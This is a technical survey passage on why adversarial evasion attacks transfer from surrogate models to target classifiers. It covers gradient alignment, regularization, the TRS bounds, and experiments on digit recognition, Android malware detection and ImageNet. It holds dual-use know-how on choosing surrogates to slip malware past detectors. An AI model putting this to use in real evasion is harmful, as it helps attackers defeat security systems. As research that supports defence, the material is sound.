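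### Gradient size, alignment and loss variability

Demontis and colleagues define three metrics. Two of them come directly from the formula.

Gradient size, S, is the norm of the target's input gradient, S = ‖∇ℓ(x)‖. The norm to use depends on how the attacker measures the budget. It is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget, the sum of the absolute entries for an ℓ∞ budget, and the largest absolute entry for an ℓ1 budget. These norms are the direct gains in the table, 5, 7 and 4 respectively.

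Gradient alignment, R, is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients at the same input. For ℓ2 attacks, R equals, to first order, the transferred attack's gain as a fraction of the direct attack's gain.

Loss variability, V, is how much the surrogate's loss at an input varies when the attacker redraws its training set from the same source:

V = E[ℓ̂(x)²] − (E[ℓ̂(x)])²

If three surrogates, each trained on a different sample, have losses of −1, −2 and −3 on a file, the mean of the squared losses is 14/3 and the square of the mean loss is 4, so the variance V is 14/3 − 4 = 2/3.

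Demontis and colleagues add V, which isn't in the formula for the gain, because real attacks take many steps and can get stuck. The loss of a very complex surrogate may have many small peaks, and the attack climbs whichever one is nearest. If that peak exists only because of the particular training sample, the target probably has no peak there. A simpler surrogate's loss varies less with the training sample, so its peaks are more likely to coincide with the target's.

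| Metric | Property of | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| S | the target | the defender |
| R | both models at once | someone who holds both |
| V | the surrogate's training procedure | the attacker |

The attacker can therefore measure only V. They could train several models, treat one as the target and measure R between it and the others, but the real target's alignment could be much lower if it uses features or data that the attacker doesn't know about. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that alignment is hard to optimise directly because it depends on the unknown target.

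### What can go wrong with each metric

The gradient size S means little unless it is compared with the score. If the owner of the linear target halves all its weights and its constant, S falls from 5 to 2.5 and the malicious file's score falls to 2.45, but the classifier gives every file the same label as before. A direct attack now takes the score to −0.05 and the transferred one takes it to 0.05, so the direct attack still succeeds and the transferred one still fails. The score divided by S, which is the file's distance from the boundary, is 0.98 both before and after the change.

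A fixed training procedure can solve this problem. SVM training, for example, penalizes any example that scores below 1 on the correct side, which ties the scale of the weights to the data. The distance from the boundary to the edge of the margin is 1/‖w‖, so a smaller S means a wider margin. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare S and V only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. They warn that a linear SVM with larger gradients than a neural network isn't necessarily easier to evade.

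S also depends on the loss. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·g)), the gradient shrinks when the classifier is confident. The linear target that gives the file a score of 4.9 then has an S of about 0.037 instead of 5. To first order, a direct attack would raise the loss by 0.037, but it actually raises it by about 0.74, or 20 times as much. With two classes, R doesn't depend on the loss in this way, because switching to another loss of this kind changes the length of a model's gradient but not its direction.

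R has other weaknesses. For budgets in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ it is no longer the share of the gain that the attacker keeps. Keeping the target's gradient at (3, 4) and ε at 1, two other surrogates illustrate this:

| Surrogate's gradient | Cosine with target | Gain under ℓ1 (at most 4) | Under ℓ2 (at most 5) | Under ℓ∞ (at most 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | 0.69 | 3 | 3.47 | 7 |
| (−1, 8) | 0.72 | 4 | 3.60 | 1 |

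The two surrogates' gradients have almost equal cosine similarity to the target's, but an ℓ∞ attacker does seven times better with the first surrogate. The second surrogate has the wrong sign on a feature to which it gives little weight, and an ℓ∞ attack moves that feature as far as the other one. Demontis and colleagues note that the definition of alignment should change slightly with the norm. The natural replacement for the cosine is the gain from the transferred attack divided by the gain from attacking the target directly.

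A study that reports only the mean R leaves out how R varies between files, which also affects the transfer rate. Suppose that two files are each 0.6 from a linear target's boundary and the ℓ2 budget is 1. If R is 0.5 for both, neither evades the target. If R is 1 for one file and 0 for the other, the first evades it. The mean R is 0.5 in both cases, but the transfer rate is 0 in the first and 50% in the second.

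*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) raises a different objection, that the cosine counts every pixel even though classifiers trained to resist attacks have gradients close to zero at most pixels and so are barely affected by them. A single near-zero entry hardly changes a cosine, but an image has many of them. The objection is more serious for malware, where an attacker may be unable to change some features. Two detectors' gradients could align closely on those features but differ on the ones the attacker can change.

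V can be misleading in two ways. If retraining a linear surrogate changes only its constant b, its loss on each file varies between versions, so V is above zero, but its gradient never changes and every version produces the same attack. If the attacker halves the surrogate's weights and constant, V falls to a quarter of its value, but the attack is again the same. A linear model also has no separate peaks for an attack to get stuck on, so the argument for V applies mainly to curved surrogates.

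### Where the first-order formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the target's gradient stays the same between the original input and the altered one. If the gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance, the true rise in the loss is within βε²/2 of the first-order estimate. The estimate grows in proportion to ε, but the possible error grows with its square. With β = 2 and the gradients from the example, an ℓ2 attack has these gains:

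| Budget ε | First-order gain | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | ±0.01 |
| 1 | 4.8 | ±1 |
| 5 | 24 | ±25 |

At the largest budget, the formula doesn't even establish that the attack raises the loss. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation requires small input changes or a model with little curvature, such as a strongly regularized one. The formula is therefore more reliable for their digit results at ε = 1 than for those at larger budgets.

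The derivation also ignores limits on each feature's value. Suppose the second feature in the example is a pixel that is already fully white. Neither attacker can raise it, so both spend the whole budget on the first pixel and raise the target's loss by 3. The formula predicts a gain of 5 for the direct attack and 4.8 for the transferred one. Because only one pixel can change, an attacker using the surrogate can no longer divide the budget badly and does as well as one using the target.

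### Adding smoothness

An attack may transfer even if the two models' gradients are at right angles at the original input, because the gradients can change direction before the attack reaches the decision boundary. *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) gives bounds on transfer that take this into account. It measures transfer as the share of all inputs that both models classify correctly before the attack and misclassify after it. In the earlier example with 1,000 invented inputs, that share is 420 out of 1,000, or 42%.

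Their measure of smoothness is the constant β from the previous calculation, which must now hold for both models at every input. A small β means a smooth model, and β is 0 when the loss is linear in the input. Their upper bound for an attack that aims at any wrong label is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + R_max)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on unaltered data, and B is an upper bound on the size of either model's gradient. R_max is the highest alignment at any input. ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives to a wrong label on an unaltered input, so it is large when both models are always confident and correct. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

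The square root in the bound comes from the angle between the two gradients. When they point in very different directions, no single step can follow both. The best compromise is a step halfway between them, which has √((1 + R)/2) times the effect on each model of a step straight along that model's gradient. For gradients at right angles, this is 71%. Demontis and colleagues' formula gives a gain of zero in that case because their attacker steps straight along the surrogate's gradient, but the bound has to cover every attack, including one that takes the compromise direction.

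To illustrate how much each term matters, suppose both average losses are 0.05, with ℓ_min = 3, ε = 1 and B = 1.

| Highest alignment | Upper bound, β = 0.2 | Upper bound, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0 (right angles) | 9.2% | 20.3% |

For these numbers, smoothing both models limits transfer more than making their gradients perpendicular does. Halving B also lowers the bound, from 12.5% to 5.6% when β = 0.2 and the alignment is 1.

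The lower bound is less useful. It is simplest when both models are perfect on unaltered data and the attack always fools the surrogate:

P(transfer) ≥ (c₁ − c₂ − ε√(2 − 2R_min)) / (ε − c₂)

R_min is the lowest alignment at any input. Roughly, c₁ is the shortest distance that any input has to move along the surrogate's gradient to change its label, and c₂ is the longest such distance for the target. Yang and colleagues lower c₁ and raise c₂ to allow for curvature.

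With ε = 1, c₁ = 0.9, c₂ = 0 and a lowest alignment of 0.96, at least 62% of attacks transfer. But the bound is above zero only if c₁ is larger than c₂, which means the input nearest to the surrogate's boundary must be farther from it than any input is from the target's boundary. When the surrogate is an exact copy of the target, c₁ can't be larger than c₂, so the bound is zero or less, even though every attack would transfer. The lower bound therefore supports the idea that alignment helps, but it can't give a useful estimate for similar models.

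### What the bounds assume

Yang and colleagues' assumptions exclude many of the classifiers in earlier experiments. Alignment is undefined for decision trees. Many neural networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged. Their gradients can jump where ReLU bends, so no finite β holds everywhere.

The bounds also depend on the worst case over all inputs. If the two models' gradients point in opposite directions at a single input, R_min is −1 and the lower bound is useless. The upper bound has a similar problem with ℓ_min. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, the loss on a model's predicted label is at most log C, where C is the number of classes. So if either model misclassifies at least one possible input, ℓ_min is at most 0.69 with two classes and 2.3 with ten. The denominator then stays positive only for small budgets or very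 flat models.

A separate theorem in the same paper does not use gradients. It assumes that each model misclassifies at most a share e of unaltered inputs, and that the attack changes the probability of any set of inputs by at most ρ. If the attack fools the surrogate with probability 1 − α, it fools the target with probability at least 1 − α − 2e − ρ. When e and ρ are small, the two models agree on nearly all unaltered inputs, and therefore on nearly all altered ones.

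This theorem suits attacks that imitate normal data, such as Fogla and colleagues' blended network packets, but it isn't much help with the usual attacks on digits. MNIST images have a pure black background, so an attack that turns it slightly grey produces images that never occur in the data. The value of ρ is then close to 1 and the guarantee disappears.

Yang and colleagues also tested the upper bound's main implication, that reducing alignment is not enough. They trained ensembles of networks on MNIST with a penalty on the alignment between members, and attacked them with 50 steps of projected gradient descent and full knowledge of the ensemble. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the ensemble classified none of the attacked digits correctly. Adding a penalty on the size of the gradient at each training point raised accuracy under attack to 73.4%. Penalising the largest gradient near each point instead,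 as the full TRS method does, raised it to 93.0%.

These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of transfer. Smaller gradients make each network harder to fool on its own, so the ensemble would become more robust even if attacks transferred between its members as easily as before. The penalty also acts on the size of the gradient, which Yang and colleagues use as an indirect way to control β.

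### Newer theorems

Yang and colleagues' β covers the whole input space, including inputs that no one would submit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues use a less pessimistic smoothness term, the largest curvature of the loss at inputs from the data distribution. This can't exceed β, and researchers can estimate it from a sample. But the error in the first-order formula depends on the curvature all the way from the original input to the altered one, which may be unlike anything in the data.

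Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, come closest to contradicting Yang and colleagues. They split the upper bound on transfer into one term for each model and conclude that less smooth targets resist transfer better. But making the target less smooth raises the bound if nothing else changes, because more curvature makes the denominator smaller. Their conclusion depends on a second claim, that a less smooth target is also less aligned with the attacker's surrogate, which is typically smooth.

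Lower alignment would have to outweigh the extra curvature, and the bound doesn't guarantee that it does. With the invented numbers above and an alignment of 1, the target's term is 6.3% when its β is 0.2 and 25% when its β is 0.8. If the rougher target's gradients were at right angles to the surrogate's, its term would still be 10.1%, above the smoother target's 6.3%. Zimmer and Karame's experiments on deep networks are better evidence for their claim than the bound, because an upper bound can rise while the actual rate of transfer falls.

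The first-order formula explains more simply how they could be right. Suppose a rough target has S = 5 and an alignment of R = 0.5 with the surrogate, while a smooth one has S = 3 and R = 0.9. For each unit of ℓ2 budget, a direct attack gains 5 on the rough target and 3 on the smooth one, but a transferred attack gains 2.5 and 2.7. If the inputs have similar scores on both targets, the rough one is easier to attack directly and slightly harder to attack through the surrogate. Whether regularizing a target protects it from transfer therefore depends on how much S falls and how much R rises.

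Other recent work replaces the cosine with different measures of similarity. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds an attack's expected loss when the surrogates are drawn from one distribution of models and the targets from another. A low loss means a successful attack. The bound adds the surrogates' highest loss on inputs near the altered one to a measure of how different the two distributions are. An attacker should therefore look for an altered input that still fools the surrogates after small further changes.

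Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, derive a similar bound from the surrogate's loss, how flat that loss is near the altered input, and the difference between the two models' losses. They assume that attacks succeed more often on models where this loss is lower, based on an observation from two attack methods on seven target models, not a proof.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves a narrower result about attacks on models that process both images and text. It shows that one way of matching image features beats another after a single step, assuming that there is a limit on how fast the target's gradient changes and that the better method's direction agrees more with that gradient. An attacker can't check the second assumption on a closed model. The two bounds based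 on flatness have the same limitation, because an attacker can estimate the surrogates' losses but not how far the target differs from them.

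## Do gradient alignment and complexity predict transfer between classical classifiers?

Demontis and colleagues tested whether gradient size, alignment and loss variability correlate with the success of real attacks. They trained twelve classifiers on each of two tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware. They attacked the classifiers directly where they could, and also through surrogates, using every combination of surrogate and target.

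### Six kinds of classifier, each in two versions

The twelve classifiers were a complex and a simple version of each of six types. Five of these types also appear in earlier transfer experiments. The sixth, ridge, is a linear classifier that fits its scores to the labels −1 and +1 by minimising squared error. A larger ridge penalty α means stronger regularization, whereas a larger C means weaker regularization.

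| Classifier | Complex version | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100 | C = 0.01 |
| RBF SVM, γ = 0.01 | C = 100 | C = 1 |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 | C = 1 |
| Ridge | α = 1 | α = 10 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers of 50 units | no weight decay | weight decay 0.01 |
| Random forest, 30 trees | unlimited depth | depth of at most 8 |

For the digit experiments, Demontis and colleagues trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. They trained the surrogates on the true labels, so the attacker never queried the target. They then altered 1,000 test images using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and averaged the results over ten different splits of the data.

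The attack follows the surrogate's gradient until the loss stops rising. It also makes a second attempt, starting from an image of the other digit moved to within the budget, in case the first gets stuck. Forests have no gradient, so they served only as targets, which left ten surrogates and twelve targets.

The malware task used the apps on which the Drebin detector was built, about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious. Each app has about a million yes-or-no features. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and legitimate apps. They trained on 30,000 apps, then added up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps, removing none because that could break the malware. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps.

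For digits, the results below give the share of the 1,000 altered images that the target got wrong, including the 1% to 3% it would have got wrong anyway. For apps, they give the share of the 1,000 malicious apps that the target missed, which was already 5% to 13% without an attack, depending on the detector.

### Simpler targets were harder to fool

When the attacker had perfect knowledge, the complex version of every classifier was easier to fool than the simple one.

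| Target, attacked directly | Digits, ε = 1: complex | Digits, ε = 1: simple | Apps, 5 added features: complex | Apps, 5 added features: simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% | 19% | 98% | 27% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 60% | 84% | 57% |
| Ridge | 100% | 83% | 99% | 34% |
| RBF SVM | 17% | 10% | 49% | 17% |
| Neural network | 31% | 21% | 57% | 35% |

The complex versions also had larger input gradients, as the first-order formula suggests. Demontis and colleagues report an average gradient size of 0.16 for the complex RBF SVM on digits and 0.08 for the simple one. As they raised a network's weight decay, its gradients and its error under attack both fell.

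Gradient size can't be used to rank different kinds of classifiers by how easy they are to fool. On digits, the complex logistic regression model had the largest gradients, but the complex linear SVM and ridge classifiers were easier to fool. The gaps between the complex and simple versions of each classifier aren't comparable across rows of the table either. C differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two linear SVMs but only 10 between the two logistic regression models, which may be why the gap is 77 points for the SVMs and 29 for the logistic regression models.

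For each kind of classifier, a two-sided binomial test on the ten repetitions gave a p-value below 0.01, which is possible only if the complex version was more vulnerable in all ten. But the repetitions all drew their samples from the same collection, so the test rules out a lucky split but can't show that the result would hold on other data.

Regularization increases the perturbation needed for evasion by a limited amount. At ε = 2 the simple linear SVM misclassified 79% of the altered digits, and at ε = 5 a direct attack fooled all of these models on every digit.

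Using a simpler model can also make a detector worse at catching unaltered malware. The digit classifiers were all about equally accurate without an attack, but among the malware detectors, the simple network missed 11% of unaltered malware and the complex one missed 5%. On these figures, if attackers who know the detector add five features to some malicious apps and the rest are unaltered, the simple network catches more malware overall only when more than about a fifth of the malicious apps are altered.

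### Simpler surrogates usually transferred better

The simple versions also made better surrogates. The table gives the average error of the twelve targets on digits at ε = 2, which Demontis and colleagues call the transfer rate. They trained each surrogate once on all 5,900 of the attacker's images and once on a fifth of them.

| Surrogate | Complex, a fifth of the data | Complex, all the data | Simple, a fifth of the data | Simple, all the data |
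|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41% | 22% | 64% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 51% | 31% | 57% | 51% |
| Ridge | 18% | 21% | 39% | 43% |
| RBF SVM | 57% | 57% | 64% | 68% |
| Neural network | 55% | 56% | 58% | 66% |

The averages understate some of the differences because they include the two forests, which misclassified around half of the altered digits whichever surrogate the attacker used. Without the forests, the average error rate is about 17% when the surrogate is the complex linear SVM trained on all the data, and 72% when it is the simple one.

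Demontis and colleagues attribute the advantage of simple surrogates to stability. A simple model changes less when its training set changes, so it approximates an unseen target better. In their experiments, the surrogates whose loss varied most between training sets were the least effective. This fits the argument that an attack on a curved model can reach a peak in the loss that exists only because of the particular training set.

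A linear SVM has no such peaks, and gradient alignment explains its results better. Two complex linear SVMs, trained on separate samples of digits, had an average alignment of only 0.14, so their weight vectors were about 82 degrees apart. Training with C = 100 fits the weights closely to individual images, which differ between the samples. For two simple linear SVMs the alignment was 0.88, or about 28 degrees. Even an attacker who guessed the target's algorithm and exact C, and had as much data, therefore did badly against the complex SVM. At ε = 2 the transferred attack fooled it on 27% of digits, while a direct attack fooled it on all of them.

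On digits, the simple version of each surrogate was better aligned than the complex version with every one of the ten targets that have gradients. This was not true of the Android data. With ten added features, attacks on the complex linear SVM succeeded more often through complex surrogates in four cases out of five:

| Surrogate | Complex version | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 83% | 65% |
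| Logistic regression | 84% | 83% |
| Ridge | 43% | 65% |
| RBF SVM | 69% | 63% |
| Neural network | 85% | 68% |

The order reversed against the simple linear SVM, where a complex linear SVM surrogate achieved 15% and a simple one 38%. A strongly regularized surrogate is therefore a sensible default for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, but an attacker who knows that the target is weakly regularized may do better with a weakly regularized surrogate. For poisoning attacks, Demontis and colleagues found that the best surrogates generally matched the target's complexity.

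### A fifth of the data was nearly enough

A fifth of the attacker's data was 1,180 digits or 6,000 apps, assuming each surrogate normally had the full 30,000 apps. On digits at ε = 2, the five simple surrogates averaged 56% with a fifth of the data and 59% with all of it. On the Android data with 30 added features, using only a fifth lowered each surrogate's result by 2 to 5 points.

Some complex surrogates did better with less training data. When trained on a fifth of the images, the complex linear SVM rose from 22% to 41% and logistic regression from 31% to 51%. This is probably because C multiplies the loss summed over the training examples. With a fifth as many examples, the penalty on large weights has relatively more influence, so the model is effectively simpler.

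Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker can succeed against most classifiers with a small amount of similar data and no queries. This conclusion depends heavily on the data being similar, because the surrogates' data came from the same collections as the targets' data, as in the 2013 PDF experiment. A few targets needed more data than the averages suggest. Against the complex ridge detector with ten added features, a simple ridge surrogate achieved 80% with all its training apps and 19% with a fifth of them.

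### Does alignment predict how much of an attack survives?

Demontis and colleagues measured the alignment R for all 100 pairs of surrogates and targets that have gradients. For each pair, they also divided the target's error under the transferred attack by its error under a direct attack. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred attack causes as much error as the direct one.

| Task | Pearson correlation of R with the ratio | Kendall correlation |
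|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Apps, 5 added features | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the surrogate-target pairs follow a straight line, while Kendall's depends only on their order. With a Kendall correlation of 0.72, the better-aligned of two randomly chosen pairs also has the higher ratio about 86% of the time, ignoring ties. For the apps, the figure is about 74%.

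These are strong results for a measure that requires no attack to compute. They are a little less certain than their p-values (all below 10⁻¹⁰) suggest, because the 100 pairs reuse ten surrogates and ten targets and so aren't independent observations.

On digits, R has an even higher correlation, 0.99, with the similarity between the changes that the transferred and direct attacks make to an image. This is weaker evidence because the direct attack on a linear model follows the gradient, so two linear models with similar gradients will nearly always produce similar changes.

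The lower correlation on the apps has at least two plausible causes. First, R equals the retained share of the loss gain only for ℓ2 budgets, and here the budget was ℓ1 and the attacker could only add features. Second, the ratio also counts malware that the target misses without any attack. The simple RBF SVM missed 8% of unaltered malware and 17% under a direct attack with five features, so a transferred attack with no effect would still have a ratio of 0.47 against it.

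A high R doesn't mean that the target is easy to fool. On digits at ε = 1, the simple linear SVM surrogate compares as follows against two targets:

| Target | Alignment with the surrogate | Error, transferred attack | Error, direct attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex linear SVM | 0.32 | 28% | 96% | 0.29 |
| Simple linear SVM | 0.88 | 14% | 19% | 0.74 |

The surrogate's gradients are much better aligned with the simple SVM's, but its attacks succeed twice as often against the complex SVM. The complex SVM's larger gradients more than make up for the poor alignment.

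Gradient alignment can also explain transfer failures that model type would not predict. Ridge and logistic regression are both linear, yet on the Android data the complex ridge detector largely resisted attacks crafted on any surrogate that wasn't a ridge classifier. When those attacks added ten features, the detector missed 10% to 19% of the malware, compared with 8% without an attack. It missed 68% and 80% when the attacks were crafted on the two ridge surrogates, and all the malware when they were crafted on the detector itself. The detector's gradient alignment was at least 0.51 with the ridge surrogates and at most 0.18 with the others.

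A defender who tested that detector only with SVMs and neural networks would have thought it fairly safe. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that no one can test a model against every possible surrogate, and recommend deliberately choosing a few that are similar to it and a few that are different. They measure similarity by comparing two neural networks' internal activations on the same inputs. They report no experiments with this scheme, but the ridge result supports including similar surrogates. A defender has the target, and so could choose the similar surrogates by computing R directly.

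### Why forests failed on digits and held up on apps

Random forests were the easiest targets on digits at small budgets. At ε = 1, their error rose from 2% to between 43% and 54%, depending on the surrogate. The same attacks left the RBF SVMs with errors of at most 8%.

Demontis and colleagues found that one of the trees labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the label. One grey level in these images is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the test separates a completely black pixel from any other.

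These trees often choose thresholds that a tiny change to a pixel can cross. If a pixel is nearly always black in one class and bright in the other, any threshold between the two separates the training images equally well. The training procedure picks from values that occur in the data, so the threshold often ends up very close to one end of the range.

An ℓ2 attack makes tiny changes to almost every pixel. Spreading a budget of 1 evenly over the 784 pixels would change each by 1/√784, or about 0.036, which is 18 times the threshold in the example. Almost every path through a tree then contains at least one test that the attack can flip.

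The forests' errors also stayed close to 50% at ε = 2, between 47% and 57%. One possible reason is that slightly brightening black pixels makes the forests classify many 9s as 8s, while getting them to classify an 8 as a 9 would require darkening bright pixels almost completely. A forest that classifies nearly everything as an 8 gets about half of a balanced test set wrong. The errors also depended little on the surrogate, which suggests that the forests were generally fragile more than that they shared the surrogates' weaknesses. Demontis and colleagues did not test random changes of the same size, which would help settle the question.

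On the Android data, the forests were the most robust targets. With five added features they missed between 4% and 7% of malware, about the same as without an attack. With 30 added features, the most the attacker could change out of 5,000, they missed at most 15%. Demontis and colleagues attribute this robustness to how forests classify. Adding a feature affects a tree only if the tree tests that feature on the path the app takes, and the forest's classification changes only if enough of its 30 trees change theirs. They note that an ℓ1 attack is very unlikely to reach all the trees.

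The type of feature probably matters too. An app either has a feature or doesn't, so there is no equivalent of a pixel just below a threshold. The two tasks differ in both the norm and the data, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Alevcan and colleagues' attack on a forest offers some evidence that the norm matters, since changing all 30 of the forest's features greatly raised its error on program files.

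### Can an attacker tell which inputs will transfer?

All of these correlations are between averages, so they can help an attacker choose a surrogate but can't be used to predict which image or app will evade the target. For example, the simple linear and RBF SVMs have a high alignment of 0.83, but attacks made on the linear SVM at ε = 2 fooled the RBF SVM on 50% of digits. An attacker with one image to submit has no better than an even chance of success unless they know something about that image.

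Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that this uncertainty makes transfer attacks much less of a threat than the averages suggest. They give the example of someone who alters their appearance to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low because failure could be disastrous.

One study tested how predictable transfer is when the attacker knows almost everything about the target. It trained one convolutional network on MNIST as the surrogate and 100 more as targets, all with the same design, algorithm and training images but different random initial weights. It then made 100 evasion points from each of 1,000 test images. On average, a point fooled 8% of the targets, or 2% when the target had to give the same wrong label as the surrogate.

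The type of attack probably explains much of this low rate. Katzir and Elovici's method moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and produces points very close to it. The 8% is therefore weak evidence of how often attacks transfer when the attacker pushes points further past the boundary, as Demontis and colleagues did.

Katzir and Elovici repeated the experiment with larger networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and added a second surrogate. The two surrogates again differed only in their initial weights. Attacks through the two surrogates had the same outcome for 80% of the pairs of evasion point and target, but in many of these pairs neither attack worked. Agreement fell to 27% when Katzir and Elovici left out points that had fooled none of the targets.

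The 27% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because an attacker who fears failure also wants to know which points will fail. But it does show that one surrogate's successes do not reliably predict another's, even when the two models are as similar as separate training runs allow.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting whether a given point will transfer is "practically impossible" without knowing the target's parameters. Their MNIST results are more encouraging for the attacker. The share of targets that a point fooled varied very little between the 100 points made from one image, with an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all points. Whether an attack transferred therefore depended mostly on the starting image. An attacker who knows the target's design and training data could train 100 networks, as they did, and look for the few images whose points fool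 80% or more of them. Those points would probably fool another network trained in the same way at about the same rate.

This gives the attacker a good estimate of the odds, but it helps only an attacker who is free to choose the image. It would work less well on the colour photographs, because points made from the same photograph varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

The estimate also depends on knowing what kind of model the target is. When Katzir and Elovici submitted the MNIST points to 100 random forests, the average success rate was 74%, compared with 8% on the networks. The correlation between a point's success rates on the networks and on the forests was only 0.24. The high rate on forests fits the other digit experiment, where even points that barely crossed the surrogate's boundary usually fooled the forests.

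*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites this warning as a reason to test transfer in realistic settings, including ones where a failed attempt has serious consequences. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks, like other known attacks on models that the attacker can't inspect, are not guaranteed to succeed.

How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A spammer who sends a thousand altered messages with an 8% success rate would get about 80 through. A malware author who can scan files with the target product before using them, like the attacker in Kaspersky's exercise, can discard the ones that fail. The traveller at the airport has one attempt and can't test it first.

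## Does regularization help or hurt when the models are deep networks?

The classical experiments suggested that an attacker should usually train a strongly regularized surrogate and that a defender should strongly regularize the target. This advice is harder to apply to deep networks, which have no single setting that controls complexity the way C does in an SVM. Engineers can penalize large weights, train on altered inputs or change the learning rate, and each choice affects transfer differently.

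### Adversarially trained surrogates

In adversarial training, engineers keep altering the training images to fool the network in its current state, and train it to classify the altered images correctly. The network therefore learns to keep its loss low at the worst point within a budget ε of each image. For an ℓ∞ budget, that worst loss is, to first order,

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

The second term is the budget times the gradient size S for ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training therefore works roughly like a penalty on large input gradients, which makes it a form of regularization.

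*Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, takes its title from the observation that surrogates with a little adversarial training produce evasion points that transfer better. According to Zimmer and Karame, the paper found that regularization tends to increase the alignment between models' gradients, though how much depends on the regularizer.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested adversarially trained surrogates on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The surrogates were four small networks and the targets were eight larger ones, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The adversarial training used changes of up to 2 of the 255 intensity levels per pixel, and the attack changed 2,000 images by up to 16 levels per pixel. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

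| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced more effective attacks than ordinary ones against all the adversarially trained targets, and in 27 of 32 pairings with ordinary targets. They helped most when the target had a different kind of architecture. For example, an ordinary vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was 52% accurate on average against attacks from the three convolutional surrogates with ordinary training, and 35% accurate when those surrogates were adversarially trained.

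Four of the five exceptions were pairs of related architectures. Attacks through an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the larger EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.4%, compared with 22.9% for attacks through an adversarially trained B0. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with an ordinary network from that family. This resembles the Android malware results, where a weakly regularized surrogate could do better against a weakly regularized target.

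The choice of architecture mattered about as much as the training. Attacks through the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 left ordinary targets 22.8% accurate on average, making it a better surrogate than the adversarially trained versions of the other three networks. Having fewer parameters did not make a network a better surrogate. Attacks through the smallest one, an ordinary MobileNetV2 with 3.5 million parameters, left ordinary targets 40.0% accurate, compared with 28.5% for a DenseNet121 with 8.1 million. Four architectures are too few to rule out an effect of size, but these results give an attacker no reason to choose a network just for being small.

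### Is the budget too large?

Awad and colleagues attacked with a budget of 16 levels, eight times the budget their networks were trained against. Direct attacks with only 5 levels had already reduced all 36 of their adversarially trained networks to below 13% accuracy. The 13.2% in the table therefore doesn't show that the networks share weaknesses at the budget they were trained against.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that attacks with a budget of 16/255 can damage an image's content so badly that many models fail for reasons unrelated to shared weaknesses. It tested projected gradient descent attacks on 500 images that all the compared models had classified correctly. At 16/255, attacks crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time on average, while attacks crafted on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a vision transformer,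 fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time.

The budget was the same in both cases, so the amount of distortion alone can't explain the difference. The changes made using the adversarially trained surrogate may have fallen on the parts of the image that show the object. If so, some of the altered images may no longer clearly match their labels. Asking people to label these images would help settle this.

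At 4/255, attacks through an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images, while attacks through the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on only 0.4%. The adversarially trained network was the better surrogate, but an attacker would seldom succeed with it.

### Smoothing the attack instead of the surrogate

An attacker can get some of the benefit of a smoother surrogate without retraining the model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and compared many of them under the same conditions, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 1,000 images.

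The MI-FGSM attack follows a running average of the gradients from previous steps. A later version, VMI-FGSM, also adjusts each gradient using the average gradient at random points nearby. On average, the 12 models other than the surrogate misclassified 33.1% of images altered with MI-FGSM and 48.8% of those altered with VMI-FGSM.

This is consistent with Demontis and colleagues' explanation of why simple surrogates work, because averaging the gradient over the surrounding region reduces the influence of small peaks in the surrogate's loss.

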